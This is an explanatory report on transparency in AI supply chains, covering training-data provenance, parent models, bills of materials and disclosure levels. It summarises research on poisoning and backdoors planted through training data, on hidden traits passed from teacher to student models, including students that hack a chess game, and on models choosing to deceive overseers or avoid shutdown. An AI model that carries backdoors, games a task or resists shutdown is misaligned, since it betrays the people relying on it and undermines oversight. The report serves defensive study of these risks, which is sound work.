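# Supply-Chain Transparency for AI Systems: Disclosing Training Data, Components and Security Practices

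## The AI supply chain and what can be disclosed about it

Few AI systems come from a single organisation. One party collects the text, another trains a model on it, a third adapts that model to a particular job, and a fourth runs the result on rented computers. A system's AI supply chain consists of the parties, datasets, models, software and services involved in building and running it. Supply-chain transparency means telling outsiders where the data came from, which earlier models the system is based on, and how its makers guard against tampering and theft.

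Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, trace the practice of building AI on other people's work to shared datasets such as ImageNet and paid labelling services such as Mechanical Turk. Researchers then began to adapt models that others had trained, and after 2022 ordinary businesses did the same with general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama. Hopkins and colleagues regard the trend as healthy because it cuts costs and lets organisations specialise. However, information about the components is often not passed on with them.

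Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to map the network from public documents. They started from 36 large model developers, gathered over 13,000 news articles, press releases and similar pages, and used a language model to extract who supplies what to whom, which linked about 9,700 actors. They call an actor upstream of another if it supplies something the other's AI work depends on, and they call the receiver downstream. Some links are hard to guess, such as ByteDance's access to OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's Azure cloud. The extraction looks fairly reliable. Of 50 links picked at random, 45 fully matched their sources, and the team could not check the source for four of the other five. But private deals leave no public documents, so the map is probably least complete for the relationships outsiders most need to know about.

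### How a system is made, and who sees what

In a hypothetical but ordinary supply chain, a hospital buys a triage assistant, a program that reads a patient's account of their symptoms and suggests how urgently someone should see them. The vendor started with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) anyone can download, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The developer of that base model had pretrained it on a web crawl and partly distilled it from a closed model, which its owner offers only as a paid service.

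The chain starts with data collection. A common source is Common Crawl, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages. Common Crawl knows which pages it archived, but not which of them a given developer took. Developers also add licensed text, material from paid annotators and synthetic data (text that other models generated).

The developer then filters the data by removing duplicates and junk, perhaps stripping out personal details, and deciding how much of each source to keep. Hardly anyone outside the company sees this step. Islam and Zaman (2026) point out in *What Carries Forward?* that naming Common Crawl does not show which material the developer selected or how the developer transformed it. Two developers could both truthfully name Common Crawl and train on very different text.

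In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across the whole corpus. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of six models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes this process in unusual detail. The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, and its pretraining pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens in all. It then continued with a "mid-training" stage on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, trained five specialist versions with reinforcement learning, merged them into one model, and fine-tuned the result on demonstrations. The team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate checkpoints, the training logs and the code. For the later stages, it released pipelines for regenerating the data, which probably give outsiders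 a little less than the data itself would.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is easy to leave out of an account of a supply chain. The base-model developer in the hospital's chain sent prompts to the closed model, collected the answers and trained on them, but never saw the data the closed model was trained on. The closed model's owner saw, at most, a customer making a lot of requests. The developer also has a reason not to disclose the distillation. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing ones. The closed model is part of the assistant's lineage, the chain of parent models a model derives from, but the downloaded files may not mention it.

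The vendor, which now fine-tunes a base model, knows its own triage notes well but knows only what the developer published about the base model, and open weights do not imply open data. Islam and Zaman checked the official documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 criteria on average, compared with 16.1 for the 14 whose developers also shared training code and data resources. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the corpus, five adequately explained how the developer acquired the data, and none gave an adequate breakdown by subject area. Partial answers score zero, so a vendor may know somewhat more than these figures suggest, but it will rarely know what text the corpus contained.

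Packaging turns the trained weights into files that people can download and run, often in several compressed versions; the K2 Team published 23. If the developer also publishes a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, the vendor can confirm that it received the same file. A matching hash is not evidence of how the model was trained. An attestation, which is a signed statement that someone carried out a given step on given inputs, could provide that evidence.

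In the last step, hosting, a cloud company runs the assistant. Any of the firms involved may add a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in such a chain can see only the prompts it added itself, an example of what accountability researchers call the "accountability horizon". The hospital, at the end of the chain, has only the assistant's interface, a contract and whatever the vendor chose to document.

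### Why the origins blur

The hospital mostly could not work out the rest by studying the assistant, because different combinations of upstream steps can produce a model with the same behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues model a supply chain as a directed graph, in which every dataset or model is a node and an arrow runs from each input to whatever someone made from it. They compare the result to a blended soup, since an inspector cannot take a model apart and look at each ingredient.

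Each organisation generally knows its direct suppliers, sometimes their suppliers, and little beyond. If its knowledge reaches *m* steps up the supply-chain graph, links among inputs more than *m* steps away are "hidden interactions". For example, suppose the vendor bought a set of practice triage cases that their publisher had also posted online, where the crawl picked them up. The base-model developer has then already trained on those cases. The vendor doesn't know this, so it will mistake the assistant's confidence on such cases for skill.

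Hopkins and colleagues also prove a result about how information decays on its way down. Picture *d* models in a row, each belonging to a different company. The last company must explain an individual decision, but it can examine only its own model and has to combine its findings with the explanations that its suppliers pass along. An explanation here is a linear approximation of how small changes in the input would change the output. Under their assumptions, the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

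$$C_3^{\,d-1}\,\varepsilon_d \;+\; C_4\sum_{\tau=1}^{d-1} C_3^{\,\tau-1}$$

where $\varepsilon_d$ is the error in the explanation of the model farthest upstream, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ are constants that depend on the size and noisiness of the explanations. If $C_3$ is greater than one, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, the explanations did drift further from the correct ones as chains grew longer and wider. A person who followed the drifted explanation to get a decision reversed had to change more about themselves than necessary.

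This theorem covers explanations of single predictions and assumes that the companies' errors are independent, so it does not show that a description of a dataset gets exponentially worse with each resale. The same mechanism still applies to these descriptions, because a company that cannot inspect its suppliers' work can only repeat what they told it, including any mistakes.

The vendor also cannot simply train away what it does not like. In the same work, Hopkins and colleagues studied base models trained to satisfy a fairness constraint. Fine-tuning could undo the constraint, but only by sacrificing other things the downstream developer wanted.

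Suppliers sometimes deliberately withhold what they know about risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes the failure to pass on this knowledge mainly to commercial confidentiality. It also notes that a risk may come from the combination of several firms' parts, in which case no single supplier has anything to report.

### Three things to disclose, and the paperwork for each

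The hospital's questions fall into three groups. Some concern datasets and their provenance, the record of where something came from and what people did to it. Others concern pretrained components, which are models that one party trained and another built into its own product. The rest concern security practices, such as who could have altered the training data, who can copy the weights, and whether anyone checks files before release. A good answer in one group doesn't make up for a poor one in another, since a developer could publish its entire corpus and still store its weights on an unsecured server.

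Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) made the founding proposal for datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a list of questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They wanted people to answer the questions by hand, because the main purpose for dataset creators was to make them think. They also stated that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or as proof of what a dataset contains.

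Model cards followed within months, when Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- or two-page record of a model's intended uses and its performance, broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Their template has a section for training data, though they acknowledge that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice". They had in mind models with a single task, such as detecting smiles in photographs. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations, which leaves a gap for general-purpose models. Security became a subject for such documents later still. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that the datasheet questions already cover some security-relevant information and proposes adding a few more.

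In June 2018 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) called an open meeting on the transparency of software components. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), a 2021 executive order defined a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a formal record of the components used in building software and their supply-chain relationships. NTIA published the baseline contents that July in *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners have since updated them. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes a nested list of ingredients, in which each component may have its own subcomponents. Because the list is machine-readable, a buyer can immediately check whether its products contain a component found to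 be flawed.

An AI bill of materials extends the inventory to models, datasets and their origins. The G7 cybersecurity agencies call it an "SBOM for AI" and have published a list of fields. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that the G7 list is expressly not mandatory and so sets no minimum. They say nobody has yet agreed on the minimum such an inventory should contain.

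### Who gets to see it

How much a developer can disclose depends on who receives it. Competitors and attackers can read anything it publishes. A customer such as the hospital can ask for more under contract, if it has the bargaining power. A regulator can demand documents that never become public. An auditor bound to confidentiality could examine the data itself and publish only a conclusion.

The public may also be the audience least able to use the details. Shen and colleagues expect that complete disclosures would overwhelm ordinary consumers, and they would rather write rules with journalists, academics and nonprofits in mind, who can explain the disclosures to the public. The hospital falls between these groups because it has a decision to make but probably nobody on staff who can assess a training corpus.

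### Levels of data disclosure

"Disclosing the training data" can mean anything from publishing a paragraph on a website to releasing terabytes of files. Shen and colleagues sort these forms of disclosure into five levels. They also describe gaps in how disclosure rules are specified, enforced and acted on.

| Level | What the developer provides | What the hospital would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | A description of size, sources, processing, synthetic text, and personal or copyrighted material | That the base model learned from a filtered web crawl and from another model's answers |
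| 1b: data supply chain information | When, how and from whom it collected the data; licences, consent, vendors, and who labelled the data for what pay | Whose patient notes the vendor used, and whether those patients agreed |
| 2a: membership queries | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | Whether the hospital's own test cases were in the training data |
| 2b: subsets | Some of the data, or the instructions for generating it | What the examples look like and, from a large enough random sample, whether patients like its own appear |
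| 2c: full access | The entire dataset for one or more stages | Anything it has the staff and computers to search for |

The hospital's chain contains at least three datasets (the vendor's notes, the base model's corpus and whatever the closed model's owner used), and each can be disclosed at a different level. The hospital could plausibly get 1b for the notes, a thin 1a for the corpus and nothing for the closed model. A vendor could truthfully advertise "full documentation of our training data" and mean only the notes. The training data summary, the public description of training content that EU or Californian law requires, is a level 1 document.

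The right level depends on the question. Shen and colleagues judge that level 1 is enough to learn what steps a developer took to improve data quality. Judging whether the data represent a particular population takes a large random sample or full access. Even then, the hospital should be careful about inferring from the data whether the model is biased. A developer can correct for skewed data during training, and Shen and colleagues argue that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

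Level 1 statements are also very hard to check from the model alone. A model can memorise a document without ever reproducing it, and querying the model cannot show whether patients gave consent. Membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to test whether a given item was in its training data, is the obvious tool, but overlap between sources makes its results hard to interpret. It is also unclear what counts as being "in the data". Shen and colleagues cite work in which language models completed passages word for word even though the training data did not contain them. Checking disclosures at levels 2b and 2c means asking whether the developer used the data it showed and whether it showed all the data it used. There are partial tests for whether a model was trained on the data shown, but omissions are much harder to find because a tester has to guess what is missing before looking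 for it.

### Why it might matter for safety

The safety case for disclosure rests on several things that could go wrong with the triage assistant. For each, one can test whether the harm is real and whether disclosure would help anyone catch it. Someone might have planted pages for the crawl to pick up. This is data poisoning, which means adding training examples to change how a model behaves. It could create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a phrase that makes the assistant rate every patient as non-urgent. The base model could also have picked up an unwanted tendency from the closed model's answers without anyone intending harm. A downloaded model file or software library could carry malicious code, and a vendor with no inventory would not know whether it had installed it. A thief who copied the closed model's weights could run it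 without the owner's monitoring, and outsiders have little beyond the owner's word on how well the weights are guarded. Finally, test results are unreliable if the test questions were in the training data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, graded 13 companies and found none that adequately disclosed this overlap. None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined met their criterion for it, although some developers described checks on selected tests. Neither the vendor nor the hospital can therefore tell how much of the base model's medical exam score, as quoted in the vendor's brochure, is recall.

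## Experiments on how hidden training data and parent models change behaviour

To find out what an undisclosed ingredient does, researchers train models that differ only in that ingredient and compare them. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, so the evidence comes mostly from models that researchers trained themselves, which are far smaller than the ones companies sell. Each experiment also helps show how much disclosure is needed to trace a change in behaviour. If a developer had shipped the altered model, the hospital might have needed a written description (levels 1a and 1b) or the whole dataset (level 2c) to find the cause.

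### Planted documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to see how much planted text a backdoor needs. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models trained on more text, but the team also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through each model's training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until it reached the phrase and then produce gibberish.

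The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger counted as visibly broken writing. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack had required a fixed share of the text, the largest model would have needed around 5,400 documents. A constant count is worse for developers, because a growing corpus gives an attacker more places to plant text without raising the amount needed.

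Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which roughly offsets the dilution of the planted documents by more clean text. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training updates on planted text, since planted documents each had less effect when many were packed into the same batch.

To test whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training data mattered, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%. This time the backdoor switched the model from English to German. The number of planted documents the model had seen so far again predicted the backdoor's success. In fine-tuning, the success of a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests also depended on the number of planted examples, and raising the number of clean examples from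 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The triage vendor therefore couldn't protect itself by adding more clean notes to its fine-tuning set.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not hold for every model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changes with its size and with how far its training has progressed. It compared poisoned and clean models' predictions on clean text, whereas the 250 figure concerns triggered backdoors, so the two results can both be right. Applying the figure to the largest models also requires considerable extrapolation, since Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, while the K2 Team pretrained its largest on nearly 60 times as many.

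More importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) offers some evidence on a related kind of poisoning, in which planted contributions to public web discussions favour one of two rival names. Poisoning 0.1% of tokens raised a 65-million-parameter model's preference for the favoured name by 18.6 percentage points, an increase that shrank to 7.4 points after instruction tuning. Models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect after tuning. These results are encouraging, but post-training may remove a mild preference more easily than a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the post-training data.

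In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, poisoning 0.001% of the data raised harmful completions by 4.8% and left scores on standard language benchmarks unchanged. NYU Langone, the hospital where the research took place, reports that the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models also did not distinguish the poisoned models, so a buyer comparing scores would not have noticed the problem.

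Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the vaccine part of the experiment used 2,000 articles, or one million tokens in 100 billion. Poisoning a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 such articles if the effect depends on their share of the training data, but still only 2,000 if it depends on their number. Souly and colleagues' result doesn't settle which applies to medicine. Their trigger phrase had no competition in the clean text, whereas a false claim about vaccines competes with every true one, so the share probably matters more. Poisoning also doesn't require an attacker, because training sets already contain misinformation that developers included by accident, as TechSpot points out.

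### What a list of sources could do about it

A summary of training data by source would look the same with or without 250 planted documents, which is a serious objection to relying on such summaries for security. A membership query helps only someone who already has the planted document, and a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly miss it. Full access to the data could reveal it, but a reader would still need some idea of what to look for.

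The list can still narrow the search. Planted text has to enter through a source that outsiders can write to, and some sources are much more open than others. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus. An investigator who sees strange behaviour could check the open sources before the licensed textbooks. If someone discovers tampering in a particular dataset, the vendor could also check whether its base model used a version from the affected period. This second use seems stronger because nobody has to search for the documents. It does require dataset names and collection dates (level 1b), since the name "Common Crawl" alone leaves billions of pages to check.

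Some defences need no disclosure. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which deals with models that summarise text, proposes one test for defenders who have the training data and another for those who have only the model. The first looks for training examples with unusual influence. The second alters the input in structured ways and checks for an exaggerated change in the output, because poisoning amplifies these models' tendency to rely on the start of a document. Alber and colleagues checked a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. Their screen caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. The hospital could run a similar screen now, though it would catch only the kind of error it was built for.

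Some tampering would not show up even in a complete and accurate copy of the training corpus. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts by directly altering 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested 1,025 false facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. A published hash of the weights would expose a change made after release, but detecting an earlier change would require an attestation.

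### Traits inherited from a parent model

In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment and described its steps in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything but numbers and separators. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the remaining output and ask it for its favourite animal. The student now says "cat" much more often. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

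It failed when the two models had different origins. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, report that in the original work a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, rests on shared starting weights. A simplified version takes only a few steps. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has since moved a small distance $\Delta$, which includes its love of cats. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how the model's outputs on some input change as each weight changes. On that input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A training step that pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's (under squared error, with step size $\eta$) changes the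 student's weights by $\delta = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. It follows that

$$\Delta \cdot \delta \;=\; \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The step never points away from $\Delta$, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore tends to move the student towards everything else that changed in the teacher, including the change related to cats. If the student started from different weights, its $J$ would differ from the teacher's and the guarantee would no longer hold.

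The effect may still occur when it is not guaranteed. Tang and colleagues tested this with 160-million-parameter Pythia models, which come in several versions that differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They trained students under many settings and counted the runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
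|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the bottom rows are well above chance. Other teams have found little or no transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals in both directions between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student was trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. It then named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student given the same data did so in 57 to 80%. Transfer therefore does not require a shared base model,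 but with number sequences the effect is much weaker and hard to detect without one. Transfer between families happens more readily through ordinary prose, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) finds that poisoned data of this kind can survive defences that inspect the training set.

Nief and colleagues are sceptical of the phenomenon because they found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. The effect rose and then fell as they enlarged the add-on, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. At the best setting, a Qwen student fine-tuned under its default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt and in 12.9% with an empty prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a much smaller model, so "artifact"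 is probably too strong. The effect does seem fragile, but that isn't wholly reassuring, because an evaluator who tests the model under the wrong system prompt would miss the trait.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether traits more worrying than a taste for cats could pass from one model to another in the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student with the same base model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the unmodified model and at most 7.3% for students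 of non-cheating teachers. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text answers someone would collect to distil a closed model.

### What naming the parents would add

Full access to the student's dataset would have been nearly useless to an inspector in these experiments, because the dataset consisted of numbers. Tang and colleagues found that simple frequencies can carry part of the signal. They kept only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists and drew every number in the new lists at random from those frequencies. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5 to 36%. An inspector could count the numbers without discovering that they conveyed a preference for elephants.

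The useful facts are which model wrote the data and which model the student started from, and both fit in a written description. They let a tester work out whether teacher and student share a base model, and so how seriously to take the risk, and which model's unwanted behaviour to look for. In the hospital's chain, the closed model and the base model probably have separate origins, so hidden signals like those in the number lists should be weak. The closed model's prose answers are more likely to pass on unwanted behaviour. The risk would be higher if the vendor also fine-tuned on triage notes written by another company's version of the same base model, which could easily happen by accident.

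Knowing a model's lineage also lets testers check it for hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies such traits from the change that fine-tuning made to a student model's weights. The method needs no distillation data, but it uses reference directions computed from the base model, so a tester must know which base model was used.

Disclosing only a parent model's name would often be insufficient, however. Cloud and colleagues' teacher was a stock model with a short instruction added, so "Synthetic data generated with Qwen2.5-7B" would have described the dataset accurately but concealed the teacher's preference for cats. Examining the teacher's behaviour is not always enough either. Tang and colleagues built teachers that learned to prefer bears from documents stating the preference either at the beginning or at the end. Both kinds of teacher had about equally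 strong preferences for bears, but those trained on documents with the preference at the beginning passed on much less of it. Tang and colleagues conclude that the teacher's training data must be examined too. A disclosure of parent models would therefore be most useful if it covered how the developer had prompted and fine-tuned each parent, but this is the information that the owner of a closed model is least likely to publish.

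### Ordinary text, left in or taken out

Developers also change a model's behaviour through routine choices about which training data to keep. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker filter, used in the final stage, sent flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

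The filtered models did much worse on questions about this kind of biology, scoring around chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team saw no loss of general ability. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, over ten times longer than models protected by methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, Circuit Breaking, which disrupts how a model internally processes dangerous material, quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text.

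That gives the triage vendor a practical reason to ask about filtering, because its own fine-tuning could unintentionally remove a base model's safeguards. Whether that happens depends partly on whether the safeguards come from filtering the training data or were added afterwards. However, filtered models could still use dangerous information pasted into the prompt, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and pasted text together. The models were also small, had no training as assistants, and were tested only with multiple-choice questions on a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

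A specific level 1a description would have been enough to reveal this cause. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they filtered, how, how much, or how they checked the result. "We filter harmful content" could describe the strong filter, the gentle one, or one with no effect on biology. Full disclosure would be a bad idea here, because the removed documents could help someone who wanted to do harm. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and training data but withheld those documents.

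They also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, and works less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a tendency directly, starting from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. They tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They trained one new model without most AI-related text, and two others on all the text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems either misbehaved or behaved well in high-stakes situations. They gave each model scenarios with two options and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding shutdown. They wrote the added documents around one set of questions and held back a second set.

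| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The differences between the models shrank after identical post-training but did not disappear. Under a system prompt asking for good conduct, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples. The evidence is limited because Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each, and tested choices between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. Their post-training also left out the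 reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

A list of sources could not have distinguished the third model from the fourth. The third made misaligned choices 51% of the time and the fourth 9%, but both lists would have shown the same web text and the same quantity of synthetic documents from the same generators. A subset of the data (level 2b) would have quickly revealed the difference, because a modest random sample includes text that makes up 1% of a corpus, though it would miss 250 planted documents.

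Auditors who can see the training text can still mispredict its effect. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of AIs behaving badly chose misaligned options less often than the unfiltered model, which an auditor who found those stories in the corpus would probably not have predicted. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away later.

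### Test questions in the training data

Suppose a model would get a fraction $a$ of new test questions right, has already seen a fraction $c$ of the test, and gets a fraction $m$ of the seen questions right. Its score is

$$(1-c)\,a + c\,m ,$$

which overstates its skill by $c(m-a)$. A model with a true accuracy of 60% that had seen a fifth of the questions, and got 95% of those right, would score 67%. To estimate the inflation, outsiders need fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty.

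Tice and colleagues' held-out questions show how overlap between training data and test questions can distort a result, although the overlap was looser than in a leaked exam. The documents they added discussed situations like those in the first set of questions, with an average of nearly 2,800 documents of each type per question. Stories of AIs behaving badly raised misaligned choices by six points on the first set but had no such effect on the held-out set. Testing on the first set alone would have suggested a general change in character that the held-out set doesn't support. Examples of good behaviour lowered misaligned choices by 36 points on the first set and 34 on the held-out set, so almost all of that effect didn't depend on the overlap. The overlap was about the same in both cases, so only the held-out questions could show which result it had distorted.

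A test can also mislead when none of its questions appear in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on their biology benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. They discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice in training so that their models would know the format. They disclosed this, but a developer who did not disclose similar practice could get a higher score that a buyer would mistake for greater knowledge.

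A membership query (level 2a) would reveal word-for-word copies of a test if someone asked about them. It would miss paraphrases and documents of the kind Tice and colleagues wrote, which only a sample or the full corpus could expose. Distillation may also inflate test scores. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then trained a student of the same base model on the teacher's ordinary written answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. The experiment transferred a skill, and nobody has shown that memorised answers transfer the same way. Still, training a parent model heavily for a particular medical exam might raise the exam score of a model distilled from it, and that model's developer could truthfully report that no exam question appeared in its data.

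The hospital can avoid much of this by testing the assistant on recent hospital cases that it has never published or shared. It should use each case only once, because testing sends the cases to the company that hosts the assistant.

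## Incidents traced to datasets, model files and undisclosed base models

Those experiments measured the effect of a known ingredient, but in a real incident someone notices a problem and then has to trace its origin. The cases below concern illegal images, pirated books, malicious code and a base model that a company did not name. None involves a commercial model that misbehaved because of planted documents.

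### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The nonprofit LAION built LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to images, from Common Crawl. Each link came with a caption, the image's dimensions and an estimate of how likely the image was to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. The list contained no images, so developers had to download them before training. Parts of it were used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators.

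Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found many hundreds of known pieces of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the linked images. Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explained the method to Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). An outsider who suspected that the dataset contained problematic material came to the observatory after failing to get anyone to act. The first links the team checked gave no matches.

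Searching for abuse images is illegal, so the team never downloaded or viewed them. It took the entries that LAION's classifier rated as most explicit and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may legally view such material, checked the matches and removed false ones. The team then searched the dataset for entries resembling the confirmed images, which gave it hundreds of thousands of new links to send to PhotoDNA. It also compared exact hashes stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

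According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team examined more than 32 million entries and confirmed 1,008 images as CSAM, which it thought was probably "a significant undercount". Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five times that. About 30% of the links were already dead, but developers could have downloaded those images while the links still worked.

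LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. To make it, LAION (2024) reused hashes it had computed for the images in early 2023 as a precaution against poisoning. It compared them with about 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations, along with Thiel's own, and removed 2,236 matching links. LAION treats this figure as an upper limit that refutes larger estimates. That seems too strong, because resizing an image changes its exact hash, and the lists omit images that the organisations have never seen. Still, 2,236 is about 2.2 times Thiel's count, near the bottom of Thiel's range.

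If LAION had removed only the illegal links from its public list, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a directory of abuse images. To hide those links, LAION also deleted about 65 million other entries that its filters marked as suspicious. People with old copies could then delete everything absent from the new list without learning which links were illegal.

LAION had already published the whole list and a description of its filters, so fuller disclosure would not have kept the images out. A better filter would have removed many of them. Thiel pointed out that LAION had screened for words such as "underaged", which people who post abuse images don't use, and that a child-protection organisation could have helped it remove every known image while it was assembling the dataset.

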